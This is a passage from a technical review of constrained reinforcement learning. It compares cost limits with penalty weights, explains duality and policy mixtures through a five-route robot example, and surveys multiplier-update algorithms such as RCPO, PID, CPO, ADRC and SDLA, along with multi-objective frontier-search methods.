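One can recover the right mixture by averaging the policies visited during training, or by continuing to adjust the weights while the agent operates. Either way, the requirements hold for the long-run average, even if no single policy meets them.

### What neural networks lose

A neural network can represent only some policies, so the exact theorem no longer applies. Paternain and colleagues prove a weaker result. Suppose that for every policy there is a setting of the network whose action probabilities differ from it by a total of at most ε in any state. The lowest g(λ) then falls short of the true best return by at most

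(B_r + λB_c) ε / (1 − γ),

where B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter version of the problem. With B_r = B_c = 1, λ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1.5, compared with a largest possible discounted return of 100.

Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use don't meet this condition. These networks typically output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A robot that should pass a hazard on the left or right with equal probability needs a distribution with two peaks, and a single bell curve centred between them would send it into the hazard. The convergence proof also assumes that training gets close to the highest possible L at every λ. In their test, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively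 vanished when they solved each step exactly, and shrank more slowly with an ordinary learning update. Policies that treated large blocks of the grid as one state had larger gaps, and with the coarsest blocks the agent never learned to reach the goal.

The theorem also depends on a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which these probabilities are known only to lie within a range, and the duality gap is not zero. The gap becomes zero when the range shrinks to a point. If the transition probabilities can vary, a policy has no single occupancy measure, so the linear program above doesn't apply.

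### When is a mixture acceptable?

The equal mixture of A and C meets a limit of 10 on average, but half of its episodes follow C and have an expected cost of 20. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the cost measures. If it measures wear on the robot's joints, the damage adds up over many episodes, so a designer has good reason to care only about the average. If it measures danger to people on the floor, those present when the robot follows C face twice the accepted risk, and the safer episodes don't reduce that risk. A single policy can also have this problem, because its average cost can be low even if a few episodes have very high costs.

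Szepesvári points out that randomising is also hard to justify to customers, or in an application like autonomous driving, because it raises questions of accountability and explainability. Recording the random numbers makes the behaviour reproducible but doesn't resolve those questions. The robot could instead alternate between A and C, which would give the same averages without randomness, but somebody would still have to explain to an injured person why the robot took C that time.

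Ruling out mixtures reduces the best return at d = 10 from 7 to 5. It can also make the problem much harder to solve. Szepesvári shows that with more than one limit, even deciding whether any non-random policy meets them all is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. At d = 25, though, using C alone would reduce the return by only 0.5 units, and the robot would never take D, which has a cost of 50. That seems worthwhile if people are at risk.

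### The case for limits

Ray and colleagues object that nobody can check a penalty weight before training. Duality helps explain why. The right weight is the slope of the frontier at the limit, and the frontier is unknown before training. A small error in the weight can also change the expected cost a lot. On the five routes, lowering the weight from 0.11 to 0.09 raises the expected cost from 20 to 50, and no weight reliably gives a cost of 10 or 25.

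Spoor and colleagues found something similar in simulated robot tasks. They trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, and the best weight depended heavily on the task. Even a weight selected afterwards to suit the limit could give an average cost far from it. For a limit of 25, the selected weight gave an average cost of 4.75 on a task in which the robot moves in a circle, and 28.05 on one in which it pushes a box.

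Ray and colleagues also object that a fixed weight doesn't account for safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. They add that a limit fits existing practice in safety engineering, which aims to keep systems away from hazardous conditions. A limit also fits their view that safety requirements have a saturation point.

The strongest reason to prefer a limit may be that it doesn't depend on the size of the reward. Suppose customers start paying more and every route's return doubles. At a weight of 0.15, the robot switches from C to D, and its expected cost rises from 20 to 50. A limit of 25 would keep its expected cost from rising above 25, however much customers pay. The designer could double the weight to match, but would have to notice the change first. Also, in many simulated tasks the reward is an arbitrary score for getting closer to a target, so there is no obvious way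 to justify a weight of 0.1 points per unsafe step.

### The case for prices

A designer who sets a limit still trades return against cost, but without seeing the exchange rate. On the five routes, a limit of 19 implies that the last unit of cost is worth 0.5 units of return, while a limit of 21 implies that it is worth 0.1. Somebody who chose 20 because it is a round number probably had neither rate in mind. The limit is also an extreme rule, because the hypothetical opponent sets λ to 0 for any policy below the limit and raises it without bound for any policy above it.

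Limits can also waste return when there are several tasks. Suppose two robots work on identical floors, one with a limit of 10 and the other with a limit of 30. Their best returns are 7 and 13, for a total of 20. If both took route C, their total cost would still be 40 but their total return would be 24. A single price of, say, 0.3 would lead both robots to take C. This is a strong argument for a price if harm on the two floors is interchangeable. But C would double the risk to people on the floor with the stricter limit, which may have been set to protect them.

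A price also has an advantage over a limit when safety becomes easier to achieve. Suppose a better sensor cuts route C's cost from 20 to 5. At a weight of 0.15, the robot keeps taking C and the harm falls by three quarters. With a limit of 25 and mixtures allowed, the best plan takes C in five episodes out of nine and D, the most dangerous route, in the other four. Expected cost stays at 25, and D's share of episodes rises from 17% to 44%. The designer would have to lower the limit for the new sensor to make the robot safer.

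A compromise is to use a weighted sum that penalizes only expected cost above the limit. Any penalty above the slope of the frontier at the limit leads to the same outcome as a strict limit, so at d = 25 a penalty of 0.2 per unit is enough. The two methods differ only when exceeding the limit would earn much more reward. If D's return were 100, the robot would take D in every episode despite the penalty, while a strict limit would still hold its expected cost to 25. The choice between the methods depends on which of these outcomes the designer would consider a mistake.

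### Can a single reward express a limit?

The dispute is part of a broader one about reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising such a reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted combinations leave out some of the best compromises, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. They also argued that an agent that receives only the combined number can't adapt quickly when the desired trade-off changes.

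The first two objections are weaker than they look. Mixtures fill the dents that weights can't reach, although a weight alone doesn't determine which mixture to use. No weight can reproduce a lexicographic order over a continuous range of costs and returns, but any weight above 0.7 ranks the five routes exactly as the cost-first order does. In a small problem like this, the difficulty is knowing how large the weight must be.

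Limits on expected cost are a harder case for the hypothesis. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a class of problems including CMDPs can't be formulated with a reward function that stays fixed over time. Szepesvári also concludes in his post that a CMDP can't be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with the same states and actions.

The five routes show why. With a limit of 25, the robot should prefer C to D, because D is over the limit. Now suppose a coin toss sends it along A half the time, and it chooses between C and D for the other half. Mixing A with C gives an expected cost of 10 and an expected return of 7. Mixing A with D gives an expected cost of 25, which is within the limit, and a higher expected return of 8.5, so the robot should now prefer D. No fixed reward can produce this reversal, because whichever of C and D has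 the higher expected total reward still has it when each is mixed equally with A. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, rules out such reversals through its independence axiom.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) aims to specify exactly which requirements a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. A limit on average cost fails the independence requirement, but that doesn't make it irrational in every setting. If the limit is on total wear to the robot, episodes on route A leave some of the allowed wear for route D. If the limit protects people from injury, the reversal is hard to defend, because a person in the robot's way on route D is in the same danger whether or not the coin could have landed the other way.

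## How does training reach a chosen limit?

The penalty weight on cost that matches a given limit depends on the slope of the reward-cost frontier, which is unknown before training. Many algorithms therefore search for the weight while they train the policy. Others recalculate it at every update, or change the objective so that its exact value matters less. All of these methods can finish close to the limit on some tasks, but they differ in how often they exceed it during training and in whether the final policy is a good one to keep.

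### Learning the price during training

The simplest rule raises the multiplier when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a small step size. Suppose the multiplier λ is 1, η is 0.01, and the latest batch of episodes has an average cost of 40 against a limit of 25. The new multiplier is 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 1.15, so the agent's next updates use r − 1.15c as the reward at each step. If the average cost then falls to 20, the multiplier drops to 1.10. A negative multiplier would reward harm, so the update takes the maximum with zero.

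Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, build this rule into an actor-critic method, which trains one network to choose actions (the actor) and another to predict future totals (the critic). Their algorithm, RCPO, repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and records rewards and costs.
2. The critic learns to predict the discounted total of r − λc.
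3. The actor shifts towards actions with a higher predicted total.
4. The rule above updates λ from the measured value of the original constraint.

The constraint in step 4 can limit a quantity other than a discounted total, such as average torque, which a standard critic can't learn to predict. The discounted cost in step 2 is then only a guide.

The critic learns fastest and the multiplier changes slowest, so the policy has time to adapt to each value of the multiplier before that value changes. Tessler and colleagues prove that, under this condition, training converges to a feasible policy if every local minimum of the cost is feasible. In other words, an agent trained only to reduce cost must never get stuck above the limit. This assumption is plausible for a torque limit, because a robot can always apply no torque. It is less plausible when safety takes skill, as in walking without falling.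 The proof also doesn't show that the final policy is the best feasible one.

In the main RCPO experiment, six simulated robots had to keep average torque below 25%. RCPO finished between 15.2% and 26.7%, slightly over the limit on three of the six. Fixed penalty weights were much less predictable. A weight of 0.1 left Swimmer at 32.8% but restricted HalfCheetah so much that its reward was −0.4. RCPO earned 1547.1 on HalfCheetah, at 26.7% torque. On Walker2d, though, a policy trained with no penalty already met the limit, at 24.6% torque, and earned 3364.1, while RCPO earned only 591.6 at 25.2%.

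### Why the multiplier oscillates

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) point out in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* that RCPO guarantees constraint satisfaction only for the final policy. During training, the cost can swing above and below the limit many times.

The five-route example shows one reason. With a limit of 10, the robot does best to take C when λ is between 0.1 and 0.5, and A when λ is above 0.5. Suppose λ starts at 0.45 and η is 0.01. The robot takes C, whose cost is 10 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.55. It then takes A, whose cost is 10 under the limit, so λ falls back to 0.45, and the robot keeps alternating between C and A. Its average cost over the whole run is 10 and its average return is 7, the same as for the even mixture of A and C, but the policy at the end of training is either A or C alone. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 0.5 but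 doesn't stop the alternation, because no value of λ makes the mixture better than both A and C.

A neural network changes gradually, so it wouldn't jump like this. It can still oscillate because the multiplier lags behind the cost. Suppose the policy is a probability p of taking C instead of A, so that its return is 2 + 10p and its cost is 20p. If p and λ both follow the gradient of the Lagrangian continuously, then

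dp/dt = 10 − 20λ

dλ/dt = η(20p − 10)

The right values are p = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, but p and λ circle this point without getting any closer. λ rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost well below the limit. λ falls until the cost climbs back through the limit, and by then λ is too low to stop the cost from rising further.

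*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this pattern as one known from control engineering. The gradient rule adds up all past violations, which makes it an integral controller, and a badly tuned integral controller typically lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. The paper builds on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which describes the process as an oscillator whose friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. In the example above, return and cost are both linear in p, so there is no friction.

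The convergence proofs require the multiplier to change slowly, but Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may then go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### PID control

PID control, a standard technique in engineering, adds two terms to the integral. The multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_P ξ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

where ξ is the current excess J_c − d, I is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains K.

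Suppose the cost has risen from 30 to 40, the limit is 25, and I has reached 115. With K_I = 0.01, the integral term is 1.15, the same as the multiplier in the earlier example. With K_P = 0.02, the proportional term adds 0.30 because the cost is 15 above the limit. With K_D = 0.03, the derivative term adds 0.30 because the cost rose by 10. The multiplier is therefore 1.75. If the cost then drops to 20, the integral term falls to 1.10, the proportional term becomes −0.10, and the derivative term becomes zero, so the multiplier falls to 1.00. The penalty is stronger during the violation and eases faster afterwards than it would with the integral term alone.

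The proportional term supplies the missing friction. In the example with p, adding it gives

d²p/dt² = −400η(p − 0.5) − 400K_P (dp/dt)

The first part makes p oscillate around 0.5. The second part opposes any movement of p, so the oscillations die out. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit, but Stooke and colleagues warn that this term can cause instability.

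In a Safety Gym task, a four-legged robot had to press buttons while keeping its cost under a limit of 200. Under the gradient rule, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training. PID control damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. The paper claimed the best results on Safety Gym at the time, using PPO as the base algorithm.

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, PID control had a lower average cost (13.72 versus 16.65), but one episode in a hundred had a cost above 83, compared with 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, PID control raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on HalfCheetah from 1841 to 2798, with both methods under the limit. On PointGoal,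 it cut the return from 21.78 to 6.36 and raised the cost. One likely explanation is that the controller's gains need retuning for each task. A designer who can't retune them may do no better with PID control than with the gradient rule.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO avoids the lag by working out a new multiplier for every update. It predicts how a small change to the policy would affect return and cost, and picks the change with the highest predicted return among those with a predicted cost within the limit. If Δ is the change in the network's parameters, each update approximately solves

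maximise g·Δ, subject to J_c + b·Δ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

where J_c is the current policy's cost and g and b are the gradients of return and cost. The last condition defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the predictions to be useful. H converts a change in parameters into a change in action probabilities, which CPO measures by the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

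Sometimes no change within the trust region brings the predicted cost under the limit, for instance when the current policy's cost is far above it. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and moves in the direction that reduces the predicted cost fastest, as far as the trust region allows. CPO checks either kind of step against its samples and shortens it if necessary.

The predictions have several sources of error. *TRC* (2023) explains that CPO replaces return and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. Suppose a step of size x changes the true cost to 24 + 10x + 50x². The linear prediction is 24 + 10x, so a step of 0.1 appears to meet a limit of 25, but the true cost after that step is 25.5. The samples also come only from the current policy, and a new policy may lead the agent into different states. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*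 (2026) notes that the resulting estimates match the true values and their gradients only at the current policy. Finally, J_c is estimated from a batch of episodes. If the estimate is 2 too low, CPO may aim for a true cost of 27 under the same limit.

These errors matter because CPO tends to use all the cost its predictions allow, leaving no margin. Belouadah and colleagues report that, with a limit of 25, its final cost was 19.6 on the Ant task, 26.9 on PointGoal and 33.3 on CarButton. C-TRPO, a later variant designed so that its trust region contains only safe policies, ended at 34.8 on CarButton, so changing the shape of the trust region doesn't solve the problem by itself.

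*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the method, does bound the violation after each update. If the current policy is feasible and CPO solves its problem exactly, the next policy's discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²

where ε_c is the largest average change in future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 0.1, the allowed excess is 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so in this case the guarantee rules out nothing.

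Satija and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee for a different method. In each state, they add the expected cost so far to the expected cost still to come and keep the total within the limit. They prove that, when costs are known exactly, a feasible policy stays feasible after an update if its action probabilities in any state change by at most

(d − J_c) / (2 c_max T²)

where c_max is the largest cost of one step and T is the length of an episode. With a limit of 25, a current cost of 20, a largest step cost of 1 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the allowed change is 0.0000025. It shrinks further as the cost approaches the limit. Larger updates are possible, but not with the same guarantee. The method also imposes a stricter condition than the CMDP does, so its final policy may earn less than the best feasible one.

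### Penalties and barriers

Penalty methods keep the objective fixed throughout training. P3O, for example, maximises

J_r − κ max(0, J_c − d)

With a limit of 10, any κ above 0.5 makes the even mixture of A and C the single best choice, which no fixed multiplier λ can do. But κ must exceed the unknown λ*, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that a very large κ amplifies errors in the estimated gradient.

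Results in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggest how a penalty can fail. On HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees first-person images, P3O met a limit of 50 at all three difficulty levels of one task, with costs of 30 to 41. On Precipice Plunge, a task with the same limit, its costs were 176, 179 and 429. A penalty factor too small for the second task could explain this pattern, but so could poor optimisation.

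Barrier methods start penalising the agent before it reaches the limit. IPO adds a term such as μ log(d − J_c) to the objective, which falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches d. On the five routes with mixtures allowed, a limit of 25 and μ = 0.1, the best policy has a cost of 24 and a return of 12.4, compared with 12.5 at the limit. A smaller μ would bring the cost closer to the limit. But the logarithm is undefined at or above the limit, so training has to start from a policy whose cost is below it. Stooke and colleagues consider this a problem for randomly initialised agents and for noisy cost estimates.

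Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combine features of both approaches. If x is the excess J_c − d, their algorithm, IP3O, applies a penalty of

- κx when x is zero or positive
- κα(exp(x/α) − 1) when x is negative

Above the limit, this function is the same straight line as P3O's penalty. Below the limit, the penalty is negative, so it acts as a small bonus for safety. The bonus levels off at κα, which stops the agent from giving up the task to collect more of it. Unlike a logarithm, the function is defined everywhere, so training can start from an unsafe policy.

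Hazra and colleagues state that their method recovers a solution of the constrained problem if κ is at least λ*. In the five-route example, the match appears to be only approximate. At d = 25, λ* is 0.1. With κ = 0.2 and α = 1, the bonus keeps the robot's cost at about 24.3, with a return of 12.43 instead of 12.5. The loss is small, and some margin below the limit may help when cost estimates are noisy. Hazra and colleagues' separate worst-case bound also includes an error term that grows with α.

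### Making the last policy usable

If the average over training is good but the last policy isn't, one solution is to keep the oscillation. The state-augmented method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues gives the policy the current multipliers as an extra input and trains it over many possible values. During operation, the agent keeps updating the multipliers from the costs it incurs. On the five routes with a limit of 10, the robot would take C while λ is below 0.5 and A while it is above, and its long-run average would meet the limit. The method is suitable only where a mixture of policies is acceptable.

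Another solution is to change the problem so that the oscillation dies out. Spoor and colleagues mention a regularised Lagrangian method that Ding and colleagues published in 2023, which aims to guarantee safety beyond long-run averages. It adds a bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic term in the multiplier. With a quadratic term of τλ²/2, the gradient rule becomes

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d − τλ))

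The new term pulls λ towards zero, which damps oscillations. The bonus for randomness breaks ties such as the one between A and C. Together they give the problem a single solution, and the latest policy converges to it as training continues.

With the quadratic term alone, however, the mixture of A and C settles slightly above the limit, where J_c − d = τλ. At a limit of 10, λ is 0.5, so τ = 1 gives a cost of 10.5 and τ = 0.1 gives 10.05. A smaller τ reduces the violation but also weakens the damping, so the oscillation takes longer to die out.

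### New multiplier rules in 2026

Three papers from 2026 propose ways to make the multiplier respond faster. The CSPO algorithm of Belouadah and colleagues adds a temporary correction to λ whenever the cost is over the limit. The correction is αx/‖∇J_c‖², where x is the excess and ‖∇J_c‖ measures how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy's parameters. With α = 0.3 and an excess of 15, the correction is 0.45 if the squared norm is 10 and 4.5 if it is 1. The correction is smaller when the cost is more sensitive because a large step could then overshoot.

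The correction disappears once the policy is feasible, so CSPO has the same candidate solutions as the original problem. On the Humanoid task, CSPO took an average of 2.3 epochs to get back under the limit where the cost was least sensitive and 6.2 where it was most sensitive. It kept at least about 99% of its return in both cases. But no single value of α suits every task. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, and they acknowledge that noisy cost gradients can make the scaling less effective.

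#### Disturbance rejection

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) from engineering. They make two changes to PID control. First, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ to steer the cost toward a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit, which avoids a sudden, very large penalty at the start. If the cost starts at 75 and isn't changing, the limit is 25, and the target's speed setting is 0.1, the target is about 62 after 10 units of training time and 27 after 50. Second, the algorithm keeps a running estimate of changes in cost caused by noise or the policy's own learning, and adjusts λ to counteract them.

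The resulting formula has the same proportional, integral and derivative terms as PID control, but it measures errors from the moving target. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks with four base algorithms: PPO and TRPO, which learn only from fresh experience, and DDPG and TD3, which also reuse old experience. The table gives the share of training during which the cost exceeded the limit.

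| Task and base algorithm | Gradient rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush, TRPO | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| CarPush, DDPG | 66% | 52% | 47% |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| RacecarGoal, DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the lowest rate in every row, but its advantage on RacecarGoal was nearly zero with DDPG and TD3. With PPO on the same task, the standard deviations were over 20 percentage points, about as large as the gap between ADRC and PID. Even at the best rate in the table, the agent was over the limit for more than a quarter of training.

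In an ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal, both changes appeared to help. The full method was over the limit 33% of the time, compared with 65% without the moving target and 54% without the disturbance estimate's adjustable gain. Every setting Zhang and colleagues tried beat both older rules, so they describe ADRC as robust to its settings. But changing the proportional gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, so a designer would need to tune it.

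#### A strongly convex response

Yu and colleagues start from the fact that, for a policy with a fixed cost, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is either zero or as large as possible. Their method, SDLA, replaces this switch with a smooth response. After each batch of episodes with returns R and costs C, it picks the λ between 0 and λ_max that minimises

τ log(average of exp((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − J_c) + λ²/(2β)

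The quadratic term makes this function strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It therefore has exactly one minimum, which a simple search finds without a step size for λ. At a minimum between the two ends of the range, λ satisfies

λ = β(J_c + m − d)

where m is a weighted average of episode costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high value of R − λC. If every episode costs the same, m equals J_c, and the penalty starts when the cost reaches half the limit. With d = 25 and the default β = 0.1, a steady cost of 10 gives λ = 0, a cost of 20 gives 1.5, and a cost of 25 gives 2.5.

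On two walking tasks with a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian was over the limit in 38.7% of training updates on Ant and 41.7% on Walker2d. With SDLA's early penalty, these shares were only 6.7% and 13.0%. The final return was almost the same on Ant (3200 versus 3206) and slightly higher on Walker2d. The multiplier λ moved at least ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, which suggests that responding on time matters more than keeping λ steady.

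On HASARD, SDLA was the only one of seven methods to meet the limit in all 18 combinations of task and difficulty, and in each one it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. But the baselines were archived runs, and something other than the multiplier may explain part of the gain. At the easiest level of the Armament Burden task, SDLA had a return of 19.46 and a cost of 12.80, while unconstrained PPO had a return of 9.68 and a cost of 109.30. Adding a constraint can't raise the highest possible return, however the multiplier is set, so PPO must have trained poorly there.

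SDLA's early penalty can also waste return. On the five routes with mixtures allowed, a limit of 25 and β = 0.1, it settles at λ = 0.5 and a cost of 15, with a return of 9.5 when the limit allows 12.5. Setting β to 0.004 would give the right answer, but calculating that value requires knowing the optimal multiplier, λ*. The optimality theorem of Yu and colleagues likewise assumes that β is already matched to λ*. Their theory covers small problems with a separate entry for each state and action, and they rely on experiments for neural networks.

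### Guarantees during training and at the end

The guarantees below depend on each method's assumptions, which neural networks trained on noisy samples rarely meet in full.

| Method | During training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient rule (RCPO) | None | A feasible policy, if λ changes slowly enough and every local minimum of the cost is feasible |
| PID control | None, though a simplified model predicts less oscillation | The limit holds if the policy and multiplier settle |
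| CPO | A bound on the excess after each update, often too loose to be useful | The same bound |
| Very small updates (Satija and colleagues) | Every policy is feasible if the first one is and costs are known exactly | A feasible policy, possibly with a lower return than necessary |
| Penalty (P3O) | None | The best feasible policy, if κ exceeds λ* and training finds the optimum |
| Barrier (IPO) | Feasible if training starts feasible and cost estimates are exact | A cost slightly below the limit |
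| State augmentation | None | The long-run average meets the limit, but individual episodes can exceed it |
| Regularised Lagrangian | None for every update | The last policy converges, with a small error that depends on τ |
| ADRC | A bound on average violation in a simplified model | The cost stays near the limit in the same model |
| SDLA | None for every update | Bounds on violation and lost return in small problems |

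A designer who trains in a simulator can use the gradient rule and then choose among the saved policies. The designer must measure each candidate's cost on new episodes, because costs can cycle above and below the limit during training and the last policy may exceed it. An agent that learns in the real world should stay within the limit throughout training. Only the barrier and the very small updates guarantee this, and only if they start from a feasible policy and use exact costs. An agent can only estimate those costs from its episodes.

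## How is a whole frontier found and scored?

Training for one limit gives at most one point on the frontier, so a designer who wants to see the trade-off before choosing a limit needs a set of policies with different costs and returns. The simplest way to get this set is to train many times with different weights or limits. Multi-objective algorithms are designed to waste fewer runs, but some of them can't find a policy like route B, which no weight selects even though no other single route dominates it. Hypervolume, a common score for comparing the resulting sets, can favour a set in which every policy breaks the designer's limit.

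### Sweeping the weight or the limit

A weight sweep trains a separate policy for each of several fixed weights on cost. Each run is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, but evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced policies. On the five routes, a sweep of ten weights from 0.05 to 0.95 produces D once, C four times, A five times and B never.

A limit sweep trains one policy for each of several cost limits. With limits of 5, 15, 25 and 55, it can find A, B, C and D. This sweep can waste runs too, since every limit from 20 to 49 leads to C. It also finds B only if the training algorithm can solve the problem for a single route. An algorithm that adjusts a multiplier alternates between A and C at d = 15, as it does at d = 10, but a fixed penalty of more than 1.4 per unit of cost above 15 selects B. Missing B matters only if the designer rules out mixtures.

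Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that limit sweeps become impractical with many objectives. A sweep with ten levels for each limit needs ten runs for two objectives and 100 million for nine.

### Learning the preference

Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2022), in *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework*, treat the reward and the costs as separate objectives. Their framework, LP3, learns which preference over those objectives leads to a policy that meets the constraints. It has two parts, and a designer can choose each separately:

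- a rule for learning the preference
- an algorithm for improving the policy under the current preference

The Lagrangian method is one such combination, with the multiplier λ as its preference. Huang and colleagues report that some new combinations perform better. One of these learns a set of policies that satisfy the constraints, for a designer who doesn't know the exact limit in advance. For example, if the limit could be anywhere from 20 to 50, having both C and D ready would help.

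If the algorithm in the second part of LP3 maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, no preference leads to B. But the framework allows other ways of combining objectives, and LP3 could find B with one of those.

In *Safe and Balanced*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) argue that LP3 may learn the wrong preference because it relies heavily on estimates of future reward and cost. They also object that it lacks a proof of convergence and a bound on violations.

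### Filling the gaps

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues, C-MORL, starts with a small weight sweep and then uses constrained training to fill the gaps. It first trains a few policies in parallel, each with its own fixed weights, and keeps the undominated ones. Next it looks for sparse regions of the frontier. For each policy and each objective, it takes the distance between the policy's two neighbours and divides it by the full range of that objective. The sum over objectives is the crowding distance. If A, B, C and D are all known, B has a crowding distance of

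(20 − 0)/50 + (12 − 2)/13 = 1.17

and C has one of 1.57, so C is in the emptier region.

C-MORL selects the policies with the largest crowding distances and tries to improve each one on a single objective at a time. The other objectives must keep at least a fraction β of their current values. C-MORL enforces this constraint with a logarithmic barrier, like the one in IPO.

The rule assumes positive values, so for the five routes we can define safety as 60 minus cost, which gives route A a safety of 60. With β = 0.8, a step from A has to keep safety at 48 or more, so the cost can be at most 12. B has the highest return of the routes within that limit. With β = 0.9, the cost can be at most 6, and the search stays at A. In a task with many intermediate policies, several small steps could add up to a large one.

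But even if C-MORL finds B, it will never select it. When a user states a preference, C-MORL picks the stored policy with the highest weighted sum, and B's sum is never the highest. A designer with a cost limit should ignore this last step and choose among the stored policies by cost and return.

Liu and colleagues tested C-MORL on ten tasks with two to nine objectives, including robot movement and the heating of buildings. C-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all ten, though on a two-objective task with a four-legged robot its lead was only 3.13 to 3.10, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.25. With nine objectives, three of the five other methods exceeded the 100-hour time limit. Selecting policies by crowding distance also scored higher than random selection, 4.10 to 3.91, but this is weak evidence because each version had only three runs and the random version had a standard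 deviation of 0.31. For a fixed amount of training, starting with 11 policies gave a lower hypervolume than starting with six, because each policy got less training.

### Splitting the search into constrained problems

Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Divide and Conquer*, searches the frontier systematically. It repeatedly asks a solver, called a Pareto oracle, for an undominated policy that beats a given point on every objective. This point is the referent. Whether the oracle succeeds or fails, IPRO can rule out part of the remaining space. On the five routes, the search goes as follows:

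1. IPRO optimises each objective alone and finds A and D. Any other undominated route must have a cost between 0 and 50 and a return between 2 and 15.
2. It asks for a route with a cost below 50 and a return above 2. B, C and E qualify, and the oracle returns C.
3. C is undominated, so no route has both a lower cost and a higher return. Two rectangles remain, one with costs from 0 to 20 and returns from 2 to 12, and one with costs from 20 to 50 and returns from 12 to 15.
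4. IPRO searches the larger rectangle first. It asks for a cost below 20 and a return above 2, and the oracle returns B.
5. Three more requests fail, one for each remaining gap, and the search ends with the complete frontier.

The oracle in the experiments divides each improvement over the referent by the range of that objective, then looks for the policy whose smallest scaled improvement is largest. A small extra term breaks ties. In step 2, C improves cost by 30/50, or 0.6, and return by 10/13, or 0.77, so its score is the smaller value, 0.6. E scores 0.4 and B scores 0.23. Because this score isn't a weighted sum, the oracle can select B in step 4. An oracle can also solve a constrained problem in which the referent sets the limits.

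IPRO can stop early with a known limit on its error. After step 3, every undiscovered route on the frontier must be within 10 units of a known one on both cost and return. After step 4, that limit falls to 7 units.

These guarantees hold only if the oracle makes no mistakes. Finding a suitable non-random policy is NP-hard, and a neural network may miss one that exists. IPRO therefore revises its earlier conclusions whenever a new policy contradicts them. The number of oracle requests grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the tolerance divides each objective's range into ten parts, IPRO needs at most 19 requests for two objectives and 3,439 for four.

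Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO on Deep Sea Treasure, a simulation in which a submarine looks for treasure while saving fuel. Some of the best policies lie in concave parts of the frontier, so methods based on weights can't find them. Two of the three versions of IPRO found the whole frontier in every run, while the two weight-based methods had average errors of 5.2 and 28.6. PCN, a specialised method, also found the whole frontier, with less training, but it is designed for deterministic environments. On Minecart, a task designed so that its frontier has no concave parts, both weight-based methods had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. A designer who knows that the frontier has no concave parts may therefore do better with weights.

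| Method | Can it find route B? |
|---|---|
| Weight sweep | No |
| Limit sweep | Yes, unless training only adjusts a multiplier |
| LP3 | Not with a weighted sum |
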